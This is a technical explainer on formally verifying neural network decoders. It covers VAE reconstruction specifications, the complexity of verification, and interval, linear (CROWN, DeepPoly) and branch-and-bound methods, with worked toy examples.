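# Formal verification of decoders and other generative model components

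## Decoders, and what it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a decoder is the attempt to prove mathematically that every output the decoder can produce from a given set of inputs has a stated property. A decoder is the part of a generative model that turns a list of numbers, usually a short one, into an image, a trajectory or other output. Decoder verification is a small branch of neural network verification, which has mostly dealt with classifiers, networks that assign an input to a category. Many of the methods for verifying classifiers also work on decoders, but the property usually proved for classifiers does not carry over.

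### Latent vectors, encoders and decoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a convenient first example. Suppose the data are the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so that each image is a list of 784 numbers. A VAE for these images consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the 784 pixel values and computes a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of a much shorter list, the latent vector. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022), a tutorial, uses 20 coordinates. Each coordinate is then set to its mean plus its standard deviation times a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The decoder maps these 20 numbers to a probability distribution over images, and the mean of that distribution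 can be used as the output image. Used this way, the decoder is an ordinary function that always gives the same image for the same latent vector.

Training adjusts both networks together. It rewards the decoder for reproducing the original digit and penalizes the encoder when its distributions stray from a standard normal distribution, which Kingma and Welling call the prior. This penalty makes the decoder useful on its own. After training, as *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains, one can discard the encoder, draw a latent vector at random and decode it into a new digit. The paper plots 30 such digits and describes their quality as "highly variable", with noise scattered across the images.

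In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator plays the decoder's role. It learns without an encoder and is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, scores as real. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually over many passes through a network, whereas a VAE decoder produces its output in a single pass.

### Verification as a maximisation problem

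A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that every resulting output must meet. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write the condition as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input and y is the network's output, and require it to hold for every x in the allowed set. One of their examples is a network that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum. Such a pendulum loses energy, so F is the energy of the predicted state minus the energy of the current one. If F is positive for any allowed input, the prediction violates a law of physics.

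Checking infinitely many inputs one at a time is impossible, but a single number can stand in for all the checks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, state the problem in this form:

maximise φ(x₀, x₁, …, x_L), subject to xᵢ₊₁ = σᵢ(𝕃ᵢ(xᵢ)) at every layer, and ℓ₀ ≤ x₀ ≤ u₀.

Here x₀ is the input, and ℓ₀ and u₀ are the lower and upper limits on each of its coordinates. The later x's are the values at successive layers of the network. Each layer applies 𝕃ᵢ, a linear map plus a constant, and then a simple nonlinear function σᵢ to every coordinate. The most common σᵢ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function φ measures violation of the property. If its maximum is at most zero, the property holds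 for every allowed input; otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Testing means evaluating φ at chosen inputs. For a latent vector with 20 coordinates, trying ten values per coordinate requires 10²⁰ evaluations, which would take about three thousand years at a billion per second and still leave the points in between unchecked.

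An attack is a more efficient search. It starts from an allowed input, computes the direction in which φ rises fastest, takes a step that way, moves the input back inside the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. Any input it finds with φ above zero violates the specification. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the specification holds, because φ typically has many local peaks and the search may stop at a low one. Qin and colleagues warn that a specification can then look satisfied when it is not, and Dathathri and colleagues point to several techniques for making networks robust that later failed under stronger attacks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark whose designers deliberately planted violations where standard gradient searches have trouble finding them.

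### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU in a network is either active, passing an input of zero or more through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero for a negative input. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and maximising a linear φ becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, and even the small convolutional networks in this literature have thousands of ReLUs.

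Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the combinations in general. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that deciding whether some allowed input to a ReLU network leads to an output in a given set is NP-complete, repairing flaws in a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. This is the verification problem when the set describes violations. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known algorithm for any of them avoids exponential time in the worst case.

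The proof encodes 3SAT problems as ReLU networks. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and replacing a with 1 − a expresses "not a". Adding up these expressions for all the clauses gives a network whose output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every one. The network must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which was the delicate part of the earlier proof. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

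The problem remains hard even for some very restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is still NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. The hard cases in that proof have just four inputs, and their difficulty comes from depth. Decoders often have short latent vectors, but a small latent space therefore does not, in principle, make them easy to verify. For quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that the problem is PSPACE-hard, a still harder category.

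All of this concerns worst cases, and real instances are often easier. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Proposers select networks and properties to suit a contest, so these instances are not a random sample of what people might want to verify. One contributor ran the winning tool on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of them, even though the networks were trained with a method meant to make certification easier.

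### Enclosing the answer from two sides

The exact maximum is often infeasible to compute, so most methods compute an upper bound on it instead. They replace the set of behaviours the network can show with a larger set that is easier to optimise over, a step called relaxation. The larger set contains every real behaviour, so the maximum over it is at least the true maximum. If the relaxed maximum is at most zero, so is the true one, and the property is proved.

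An attack gives a lower bound on the true maximum of φ, since the maximum is at least as high as any value the attack reaches at an allowed input. Suppose the true maximum is −0.2, an attack reaches −0.3, and a relaxation gives an upper bound of +0.1. The property holds, but neither computation proves it, because the attack has only failed to find a violation and the upper bound does not exclude one. The difference between the relaxation's bound and the true maximum, here 0.3, is the relaxation gap. In practice one can measure only the distance between the two bounds, here 0.4, which depends on both how loose the relaxation is and how weak the attack is.

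A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. As the example shows, a verifier that relies on a single relaxation can be sound but incomplete. When it fails to prove a property, the property may be false, or the gap may be too wide. Complete verifiers remove this ambiguity, but the hardness result means they may need exponential time.

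Even if an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can contain bugs. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct result and subtract 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 they counted one incorrect result, or missing counterexample, for the winning tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype. One of their benchmarks uses the 3SAT construction to build 100 networks from formulas whose answers are known beforehand, so wrong verdicts can be detected immediately.

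Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of how the network runs. This is less of a risk when a bound clears zero by a wide margin.

### The classifier property, and what a decoder lacks

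The property that researchers have studied most is the robustness of a classifier. An MNIST classifier outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Take a test image whose correct label is 7, and let every pixel change by at most ε. The allowed inputs then form a small box around the image. For each wrong digit j, set

φ = (score of j) − (score of 7).

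If the maximum over the box is below zero for all nine wrong digits, the classifier gives the same answer for every image in the box. This φ is linear in the scores, and the correct label comes with the dataset.

Dathathri and colleagues report the two-sided enclosure for a small convolutional classifier, with ε equal to a tenth of the range from black to white. The network correctly labels 99.1% of 500 unaltered test images. For 95.2% of the images, an attack finds no change within the box that makes the network mislabel them. A semidefinite relaxation certifies 87.8%, so the share of robust images lies between 87.8% and 95.2%, with 37 images undecided. On the same network and images, a linear relaxation certifies 0.4%, or two images. Both relaxations are sound, and nearly all of the difference between them is relaxation gap. The network was also a hard case for the linear method because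 its designers had trained it without regard to later verification.

If we replace the classifier with the digit decoder, the maximisation problem keeps its form, because the layers are of the same kinds and the allowed inputs can again be a box, this time of latent vectors. But φ no longer applies. The decoder outputs 784 pixel values, and no dataset records the correct picture for a given latent vector, so there is no score that has to stay highest. The size of the box is also harder to interpret. Changing a pixel by 0.1 slightly changes its shade, but changing a latent coordinate by 0.1 might barely change the picture or turn it into a different digit, depending on what the decoder has learned.

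Verifying a decoder requires an outside standard for what counts as a correct output. Dathathri and colleagues, who also certified an MNIST decoder, compared its output with the original digit. The generative benchmark in the competition uses a different standard. Its generator produces road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network's estimate of the distance in the generated image must roughly match the request. Each standard rules out different failures and misses others. A decoder's output could be close to a reference image and still be a malformed digit, and a scene could satisfy the distance estimator without looking like a road. So one has to decide which of a decoder's possible outputs count as wrong before computing any bound.

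## What a stability specification says about a decoder

For their MNIST decoder, Dathathri and colleagues chose the original digit as the standard of a correct output. They run the encoder on a digit s to get a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent coordinate i. Let D(z) be the mean image that the decoder computes from a latent vector z. The decoder is robust at s with radius α if

‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ τ for every z with |zᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ ασᵢ in every coordinate i.

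The left side is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences over all pixels, and τ is 40.97. The allowed latent vectors form a latent box around the encoder's mean. For example, if the encoder gives a coordinate a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, α = 0.5 lets that coordinate range from 1.0 to 1.4. Each test digit has its own box and needs its own proof, and the reported result is the share of digits for which the proof succeeds at a given α.

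### The size of the box and the threshold

Scaling the box by the encoder's standard deviations keeps the same α from being harsh for some latent coordinates and trivial for others. It also ties the box to training, which rewards the decoder for reconstructing s from random draws from the encoder's distribution. The specification requires this throughout the box, while training encourages it only on average. However, an encoder with very small standard deviations produces very small boxes. A high score at α = 0.5 may therefore result more from a precise encoder than from a stable decoder, and the scores of two VAEs at the same α are not directly comparable.

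The squared distance matches the training objective. This decoder models an image as a normal distribution with mean D(z) and variance one in each pixel, so the log-probability of s is −½‖s − D(z)‖² plus a constant. An upper limit on the reconstruction error therefore gives a lower limit on the log-probability of the original digit.

The threshold, 40.97, is the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with a different label. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it corresponds to flipping 41 of the 784 pixels completely, or to changing every pixel by about 0.23. The idea is that an output closer to s than this has probably not turned into another digit.

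This is a fairly loose standard. Because the threshold is a median, about half of the digits have a neighbour of another class within it, and the specification would accept a decoder that returned that neighbour. Even if the nearest such neighbour is at a squared distance of exactly 40.97, an output can meet the condition and still be closer to the neighbour than to s. Only an output within half the distance to that neighbour, or a squared distance of about 10.2, is sure to be at least as close to s as to any digit of another class. A separate threshold for each digit would remove the first problem but make the test less uniform.

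### Other kinds of stability

A specification could instead limit the distance between D(z) and the decoder's own unperturbed output, D(μ). *RAC* (2026), which introduces an image autoencoder with a multi-step decoder, measures this distance and calls it "output drift". The experiment adds Gaussian noise to the latent vectors of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the multi-step decoder drifts 44.6% to 80.2% less than a single-step one. These figures are averages over random noise, not proven worst cases. Drift also does not measure how closely the output matches the original photograph, so a decoder that always produced the same grey image would have zero drift.

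A Lipschitz bound is different again. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, define the local Lipschitz constant of a network on a set as the largest value of

(distance between two outputs) / (distance between their inputs)

over all pairs of inputs in the set. They measure latent distance by the largest change in any coordinate and image distance by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For the smallest of their MNIST VAEs, the average proved bound is 681 on latent boxes of radius 0.05. Moving every latent coordinate by 0.05 can then change the pixels by at most 34 in total, or about 0.04 each on average. Again, nothing in this bound refers to what the image should look like.

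A decoder can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, as a toy case shows. The image is a single pixel with an original value of 0.5, and the box is the interval from z = −0.5 to z = 0.5. The conditions are that the output stays within 0.2 of the original, the drift is at most 0.2, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

| Decoder output | Largest distance from the original | Largest drift | Lipschitz constant |
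|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every z | 0.5, fails | 0, passes | 0, passes |
| 0.35 up to z = 0, then rising steadily to 0.65 at z = 0.5 | 0.15, passes | 0.3, fails | 0.6, passes |
| 0.45 up to z = 0, rising to 0.55 by z = 0.01, then flat | 0.05, passes | 0.1, passes | 10, fails |

The conditions do combine. By the triangle inequality,

‖s − D(z)‖ ≤ ‖s − D(μ)‖ + L‖z − μ‖,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for ordinary Euclidean distances. The threshold of 40.97 is a distance of 6.4. If the decoder reproduces s with a squared error of 9 at the centre of the box, which is a distance of 3, then a proof that the output moves by at most 3.4 within the box is enough. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, use the same inequality for a decoder that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. The argument works in only one direction, since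 a decoder with a large Lipschitz constant may still stay close to s.

These conditions all start from a change in the latent vector, whereas *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a change in the image that enters the encoder. The encoder maps each slightly altered image to its own distribution of latent vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random draw from any of these distributions must decode with at most a stated error. This requirement can fail even when the decoder specification holds. For example, an encoder might place an almost identical copy of a 7 ten standard deviations from the original, at a point that decodes to a 1. The box around the original 7 does not reach that far, so the decoder meets its specification but the whole system fails. The decoder can also fail its specification while the whole system passes,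 if it goes wrong only in a corner of the box where random draws almost never land.

### Why the condition is quadratic

In the classifier problem, φ is the difference of two scores, which is linear in the network's output. For the decoder,

φ = ‖s − D(z)‖² − τ = Σⱼ (Dⱼ(z)² − 2sⱼDⱼ(z) + sⱼ²) − τ,

where j runs over the pixels. The squares make this a quadratic function of the output, and they make the maximisation harder. A linear function has no local peaks on a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Maximising a sum of squares means finding the point farthest from s, and a convex set can have many such local peaks. On a square with s at its centre, all four corners are equally far away, and an analogous box for 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

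If a verifier has only an interval for each pixel, it can easily find the worst case by setting each pixel to whichever end of its interval is farther from s. But pixels depend on one another, so the decoder may be unable to produce an image that combines all these extremes. The worst case is harder to find when the verifier tries to account for those dependencies. Dathathri and colleagues point out that linear and mixed-integer programming solvers cannot take a quadratic objective directly and need a further relaxation of it.

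Le and colleagues avoid the squares by limiting the mean absolute error, the average of |sⱼ − Dⱼ(z)| over the pixels. Because |r| = ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), two extra ReLUs per pixel turn the error into the output of a slightly larger network, which a verifier built for linear conditions can handle. With pixels between 0 and 1, a mean absolute error of at most 0.052 guarantees a squared distance of at most 40.97, because r² is never larger than |r|. But a squared distance of 40.97 guarantees only a mean absolute error of at most 0.23. Replacing the limit on squared distance with a mean absolute error limit of 0.052 therefore makes the condition much stricter, while a limit of 0.23 makes it much weaker.

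### Convex-relaxable specifications

Qin and colleagues describe a broad class of nonlinear specifications that a verifier can handle. A specification F(x, y) ≤ 0, with input x and output y, is convex-relaxable if there is an efficient way to compute a bounded convex set containing every triple (x, y, F(x, y)), where x is an allowed input and y lies within known limits on the output. The verifier introduces a variable v for the value of F and maximises v, with this convex set and the relaxed layers of the network as constraints. This problem is convex, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

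Every quadratic specification belongs to this class. The method replaces each product of two values with a new variable, which makes F linear, and then limits how much the new variable can differ from the true product. For a square y² with y between l and u, the new variable must lie between the curve y² and the straight line joining the curve's endpoints, (l + u)y − lu. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.6. At y = 0.4 the true square is 0.16, but the line allows 0.20. Over 784 such pixels, this excess of 0.04 adds up to 31, which is most of the decoder's threshold of 40.97. The excess shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving each pixel's interval cuts it to a quarter.

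Qin and colleagues can also use a semidefinite relaxation, which constrains the matrix of new variables as a whole by requiring that it have no negative eigenvalues. On the pendulum network, this raised the share of test cases they verified by 0.9 percentage points at small radii and by up to 4.8 points at larger ones.

The pendulum is their main quadratic example. Its state consists of a horizontal position w, a height h and an angular velocity ω, and its energy is

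E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the length of the pendulum. The condition that energy must not rise is quadratic because of ω², and it involves both the input and the output of the network, whereas the decoder condition involves only the output.

Because the state has only three numbers, Qin and colleagues could compare their relaxation with a search over a grid of more than 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02 around each test state, the grid search found no violation for 73.98% of the states, and the relaxation proved the condition for 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap grew to 22 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times as fast, and that advantage should grow with the number of dimensions, since the number of grid points grows exponentially.

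The paper also compares two pendulum models, one of which was trained with a penalty for energy errors. At a radius of 0.06, the penalised model provably satisfied the specification for 64.16% of test states, compared with 34.53% for the other. Its single-step prediction error was slightly larger, 0.072 against 0.054, but over 200 steps it followed the true motion much more closely. Its simulated pendulum came to rest, while the other model's kept swinging. This seems to me the paper's best evidence that a well-chosen specification can reveal something that ordinary test error does not.

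### Pixel distance and meaning

The energy condition expresses the physical requirement exactly, but the decoder condition is only a proxy for what people care about, which is whether the output is still the same digit. A handwritten 4 with an open top becomes a 9 if a short stroke closes the gap. A stroke two pixels thick and eight long changes 16 pixels, well within the threshold. If a 1 is drawn as a white bar three pixels wide and 20 tall, moving it two pixels sideways blackens 40 pixels and whitens 40 others, a squared distance of 80. The moved image violates the specification, although any reader would see the same 1.

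A distance based on features that track meaning might avoid both errors, and several recent works use one. *ObjectAlign* (2025) detects and corrects objects that drift between video frames. It compares CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a network trained to match images with captions. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once, checks that the object and the background each remain stable. The check is formal, but it covers only the frames of a given video, not everything a generator could produce.

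*LipSim* (2023) provides a perceptual distance metric that is guaranteed to change only slightly when an image changes slightly. The guarantee covers the metric, not a generator, but in principle one could combine it with a proof that a decoder's output stays close to s in pixels to get a perceptual bound. The metric is the cosine distance between unit-length feature vectors, and its feature network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the perceptual distance is at most half the squared pixel distance. At τ = 40.97 this gives a bound of 20.5, which is useless because a cosine distance never exceeds 2.

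Formal verifiers have handled semantic conditions in narrower forms. Qin and colleagues verified one for an image classifier, using distances between labels from the WordNet dictionary. Under their limit of 0.23, the classifier may confuse a truck with a ship (0.21) but not with a cat (0.28). This works because ten labels need only a small table of distances, and no such table exists for images. In the road-scene benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, the requested distance and four noise coordinates vary over small ranges, and the second network's estimate must stay in a slightly wider range around the same centre. That condition covers one attribute of the scene and depends on the estimator being right. As of late 2026, no published proof seems to bound a general perceptual or semantic distance between images over a whole latent box.

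### How much of the latent distribution the box holds

The decoder specification covers only the mean image. A random draw from the decoder's distribution would add noise of variance one to each pixel. The expected squared length of that noise is 784, about 19 times the threshold, so practically every sampled image would violate the condition, even if the mean image were perfect. Restricting the specification to the mean image is reasonable because people normally use that image as the output.

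The size of the box is a more serious limit. A normally distributed coordinate falls within half a standard deviation of its mean with probability 0.383. The encoder draws the k latent coordinates independently, so all of them fall within the box with probability 0.383ᵏ. Dathathri and colleagues do not state k. Their encoder's last layer has 16 outputs, so k is 8 if these are a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, but it could be 16. The table gives the probability for both values.

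| Radius α | One coordinate | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

At α = 0.5, where the semidefinite method still succeeds for about half of the test digits, the box contains roughly one in 2,000 of the encoder's samples if k is 8, and one in five million if k is 16. The proof holds for every point in the box, but nearly all the latent vectors the encoder would sample for a given digit lie outside it.

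The same arithmetic applies to boxes that seem wide. Le and colleagues set the width of their box from the noise on the radio channel. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of the noise in each coordinate but, as they note, not in all coordinates jointly. Their largest decoder receives 512 real numbers, and 0.9973⁵¹² is about 0.25, so about three quarters of the noise vectors fall outside the box in at least one coordinate.

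Xu and colleagues give the condition under which a bound on a decoder's error over a box also applies to random draws. They call a set of latent vectors a support set if it has probability at least 1 − δ under every latent distribution in question. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a random draw is then at most the decoder's worst error on the support set. For a single digit and a probability of 95%, the box needs a radius of about 2.7 standard deviations if k is 8 and 2.9 if k is 16, more than five times the radius of half a standard deviation given above.

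Even a box of that size contains only latent vectors near the code of a known image. Generating a new digit means drawing a latent vector from the prior, so there is no original s to compare the output with.

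## Interval and linear bounds on decoder outputs

For a latent box around the code of a known image, the methods that need the least computation find lower and upper bounds for every pixel, then calculate the largest reconstruction error those bounds allow. Interval bound propagation finds the bounds by passing intervals through the decoder layer by layer. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each value with linear functions of the latent vector, which takes more time but usually gives much tighter bounds.

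### Intervals through each layer

*Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) describes a decoder built from standard layers. A fully connected layer maps a latent vector of 512 numbers to a 14 by 14 grid with three channels. Four transposed convolutions then each double the grid's height and width, bringing it to 224 by 224. Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each convolution, and a final tanh maps every output into the range from −1 to 1.

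Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The output reaches its upper limit when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It reaches its lower limit when these are reversed. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b + 1 lies between −5 and 0. The half-width of the output interval is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so the contributions of different inputs never cancel.

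A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of the input gives the limits of the output. For example, an input between −1 and 2 gives an output between 0 and 2. The same method works for tanh and for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages collected during training. These averages are fixed after training, so the layer then only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another.

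A transposed convolution enlarges a grid. For every input value it places a copy of a small table of weights, the kernel, on the output grid, scales the copy by that value, and adds the copies where they overlap. In one dimension, with copies s positions apart,

y[n] = Σₘ x[m] w[n − sm],

where w is the kernel. With s = 2 and the kernel (1, 2, −1), two inputs x₀ and x₁ produce the five outputs x₀, 2x₀, x₁ − x₀, 2x₁ and −x₁. This agrees with the size formula in ONNX's *ConvTranspose*, part of a standard file format for neural networks, which gives 2 × (2 − 1) + 3 = 5 when there is no padding. Every output is again a weighted sum, so the rule for fully connected layers applies. If x₀ lies between 1 and 2 and x₁ between 0 and 1, the middle output lies between −2 and 0.

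Each of these output intervals is exact, but together they don't capture how the outputs are related. The second output is always twice the first, yet the intervals [1, 2] and [2, 4] also allow the pair (1, 4). The intervals for later layers must also cover the values that such impossible combinations would produce.

At the end, each pixel j has a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The bound on the reconstruction error is

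Σⱼ max(|lⱼ − sⱼ|, |uⱼ − sⱼ|)².

If this is at most τ, the decoder meets its specification on the whole box. A pixel's larger deviation is at least half the width of its interval, so with the MNIST threshold of 40.97, the proof fails once the intervals reach about ±0.23 in every pixel, even if the decoder reproduces the digit perfectly at the centre.

Interval bounds widen quickly. Using them on the MNIST decoder, Dathathri and colleagues could certify half of the test digits only up to a radius of about α = 0.01, a hundredth of the encoder's standard deviation. Their semidefinite method reached about fifty times that radius.

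### A decoder small enough to work by hand

The following decoder has one latent coordinate z between −1 and 1, two hidden values and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(−z), y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

At most one hidden value is above zero at any z, so y₁ is |z| and y₂ is z. For the target (0, 0), the squared error is 2z², which is at most 2. For the target (1, 0), it is (|z| − 1)² + z², which reaches its maximum of 1 at z = 0 and at both ends of the interval.

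Interval bounds place h₁ and h₂ each in [0, 1], so y₁ lies in [0, 2] and y₂ in [−1, 1]. The error bound for (0, 0) is then 2² + 1² = 5. No z gives y₁ = 2, because that would need both h₁ = 1, which requires z = 1, and h₂ = 1, which requires z = −1. For (1, 0), both outputs deviate by at most 1, so the bound is 1² + 1² = 2.

### The triangle relaxation and linear bounds

Linear methods remove the impossible value y₁ = 2. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation. Otherwise its graph has a bend at zero, and the smallest convex region containing the graph is the triangle

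h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's area is |l|u/2, so looser limits on z produce a larger triangle, which loosens the limits on the next layer and enlarges the triangles there.

CROWN, a method from 2018, and the closely related DeepPoly keep one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α that scales the latent box). The method starts from an output and works backwards. It replaces each hidden value by its upper line if the coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative, until only latent coordinates remain. The result is a linear function a·z + b that lies above the output everywhere in the box. Its largest value over a box with centre c and half-widths r is

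a·c + b + Σᵢ |aᵢ| rᵢ.

In the toy decoder the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. For the first output,

y₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1.

The two occurrences of z cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. For the second output h₂ has a negative coefficient, so its lower line h₂ ≥ −αz comes in, and

y₂ ≤ (z + 1)/2 + αz.

With α = 0 this is at most 1. The lower limits work out as 0 for y₁ and −1 for y₂.

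| Target | True maximum error | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The linear bound is exact for the target (0, 0), because at z = 1 both outputs are as far from the target as their limits allow. For (1, 0), the limits on each output are still exact, but the bound is twice the true value. It adds the two worst cases as if they could happen together, although the first output is farthest from its target at z = 0 and the second at z = ±1.

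The pairs (y₁, y₂) that the triangles allow form a region with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), all at a squared distance of exactly 1 from (1, 0). The factor of two appears only when we replace that region with the rectangle around it, whose corners include (0, 1). Searching the region itself for the farthest point is easy with two outputs, but with 784 pixels it is the hard quadratic maximisation described earlier, so practical tools use the rectangle or some relaxation of the squares. Semidefinite relaxation, which works with products of the hidden values, does prove the bound of 1.

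### Choosing the slopes

The lower slope α affects the error bound even in the toy decoder, where the limit on y₂ is 1 + α. With the target (0, 0), slopes of 1 give an error bound of 5, no better than intervals, while slopes of ½ give 3.25 and slopes of 0 give 2. DeepPoly picks 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. Here the areas are equal, so the rule does not favor 0, the best choice, over 1, the worst.

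α-CROWN, which Le and colleagues ran on their radio decoders, instead adjusts the slopes by gradient descent on the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risk to soundness.

A linear programming solver can also compute the largest and smallest value of each pixel under the triangle relaxations. This takes 1,568 linear programs for one MNIST digit, plus two for each hidden value that needs equally tight bounds. CROWN computes an approximate solution to these programs. If the bounds on the hidden values stay fixed, CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same optimum as the solver. α-CROWN can then produce tighter pixel bounds by also improving the hidden bounds.

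Working backwards from every pixel is inefficient when a decoder has a few latent coordinates and thousands of outputs. auto_LiRPA, the open-source library behind many of these tools, also offers a forward mode. It moves through the decoder layer by layer, bounding each neuron between two linear functions of the latent vector, so the number of coefficients per neuron depends on the length of that vector. The resulting bounds are usually looser because the method chooses each linear function without accounting for how later layers use the neuron's value.

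### How the bounds do on a real image decoder

Le and colleagues tested three sizes of their decoder on small colour photographs. A typical latent coordinate has a size of about 0.7, and each coordinate can move by 0.067 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels and by 0.67 at 10 decibels. The table gives the bound on the mean absolute error that one pass of linear propagation produces, before any robustness training.

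| Latent coordinates | Bound at 10 dB | Bound at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| 384 | above 1 | 0.19 |
| 512 | above 1 | above 1 |

A bound above 1 is useless because the final sigmoid already keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues attribute the largest decoder's failure to its many latent coordinates, but I doubt that this is the main reason. That decoder also has an extra layer, and its estimated Lipschitz constant is 216, compared with 42 for the smallest decoder. After retraining lowered the estimate to 25.5, the bound at 30 decibels fell to 0.08, even though the decoder still had 512 latent coordinates. How strongly the decoder amplifies changes seems to matter at least as much as how many coordinates can change.

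On the retrained decoder, DeepPoly and α-CROWN certified the same 211 of 700 queries, so optimising the slopes did not help at the thresholds tested. Interval propagation certified none, with or without retraining.

The same experiments include a practical version of the toy decoder's second target. When the receiver misjudges the phase of the signal, all latent symbols rotate by the same small angle. A latent box allows each symbol to rotate separately, so it includes many impossible inputs. Le and colleagues therefore added a linear layer in front of the decoder that computes all the rotated symbols from two shared numbers. With the same decoder and bounding methods, this raised the number of certified queries from 19 to 192 out of 350 for phase errors of up to 10 degrees.

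### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. If every part satisfies the condition, so does the whole. The verifier divides any part that is still undecided again. It can divide a latent box into smaller boxes, or it can choose a ReLU and consider separately the cases where its input is at least zero and at most zero.

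In the ReLU version, the verifier has to use an added constraint such as z ≥ 0. β-CROWN does this by adding a term βz, with β ≥ 0, to the upper bound. This term never lowers the bound where z ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid there, but it can lower the maximum over the original range. For example, if the bound is −z and z runs from −1 to 1, the maximum is 1, and adding the term with β = 1 reduces it to 0.

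Splitting accounts for much of the strength of modern verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list an intentionally simple tool that uses optimised linear bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the 2026 competition, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to the same library, proved 1,982.

Splitting is less straightforward when bounding a decoder's squared error. Suppose the toy decoder has target (1, 0) and we cut the box at z = 0. On the right half, h₂ is zero, both outputs equal z, and no ReLU needs a relaxation. But y₁ and y₂ both range over [0, 1], so adding their separate worst-case errors still gives a bound of 2. A verifier that only splits ReLUs would have nothing left to split. Cutting the latent interval further into pieces of width w lowers the bound to 1 + w², so eight pieces of width ¼ are enough to prove that the error is at most 1.07.

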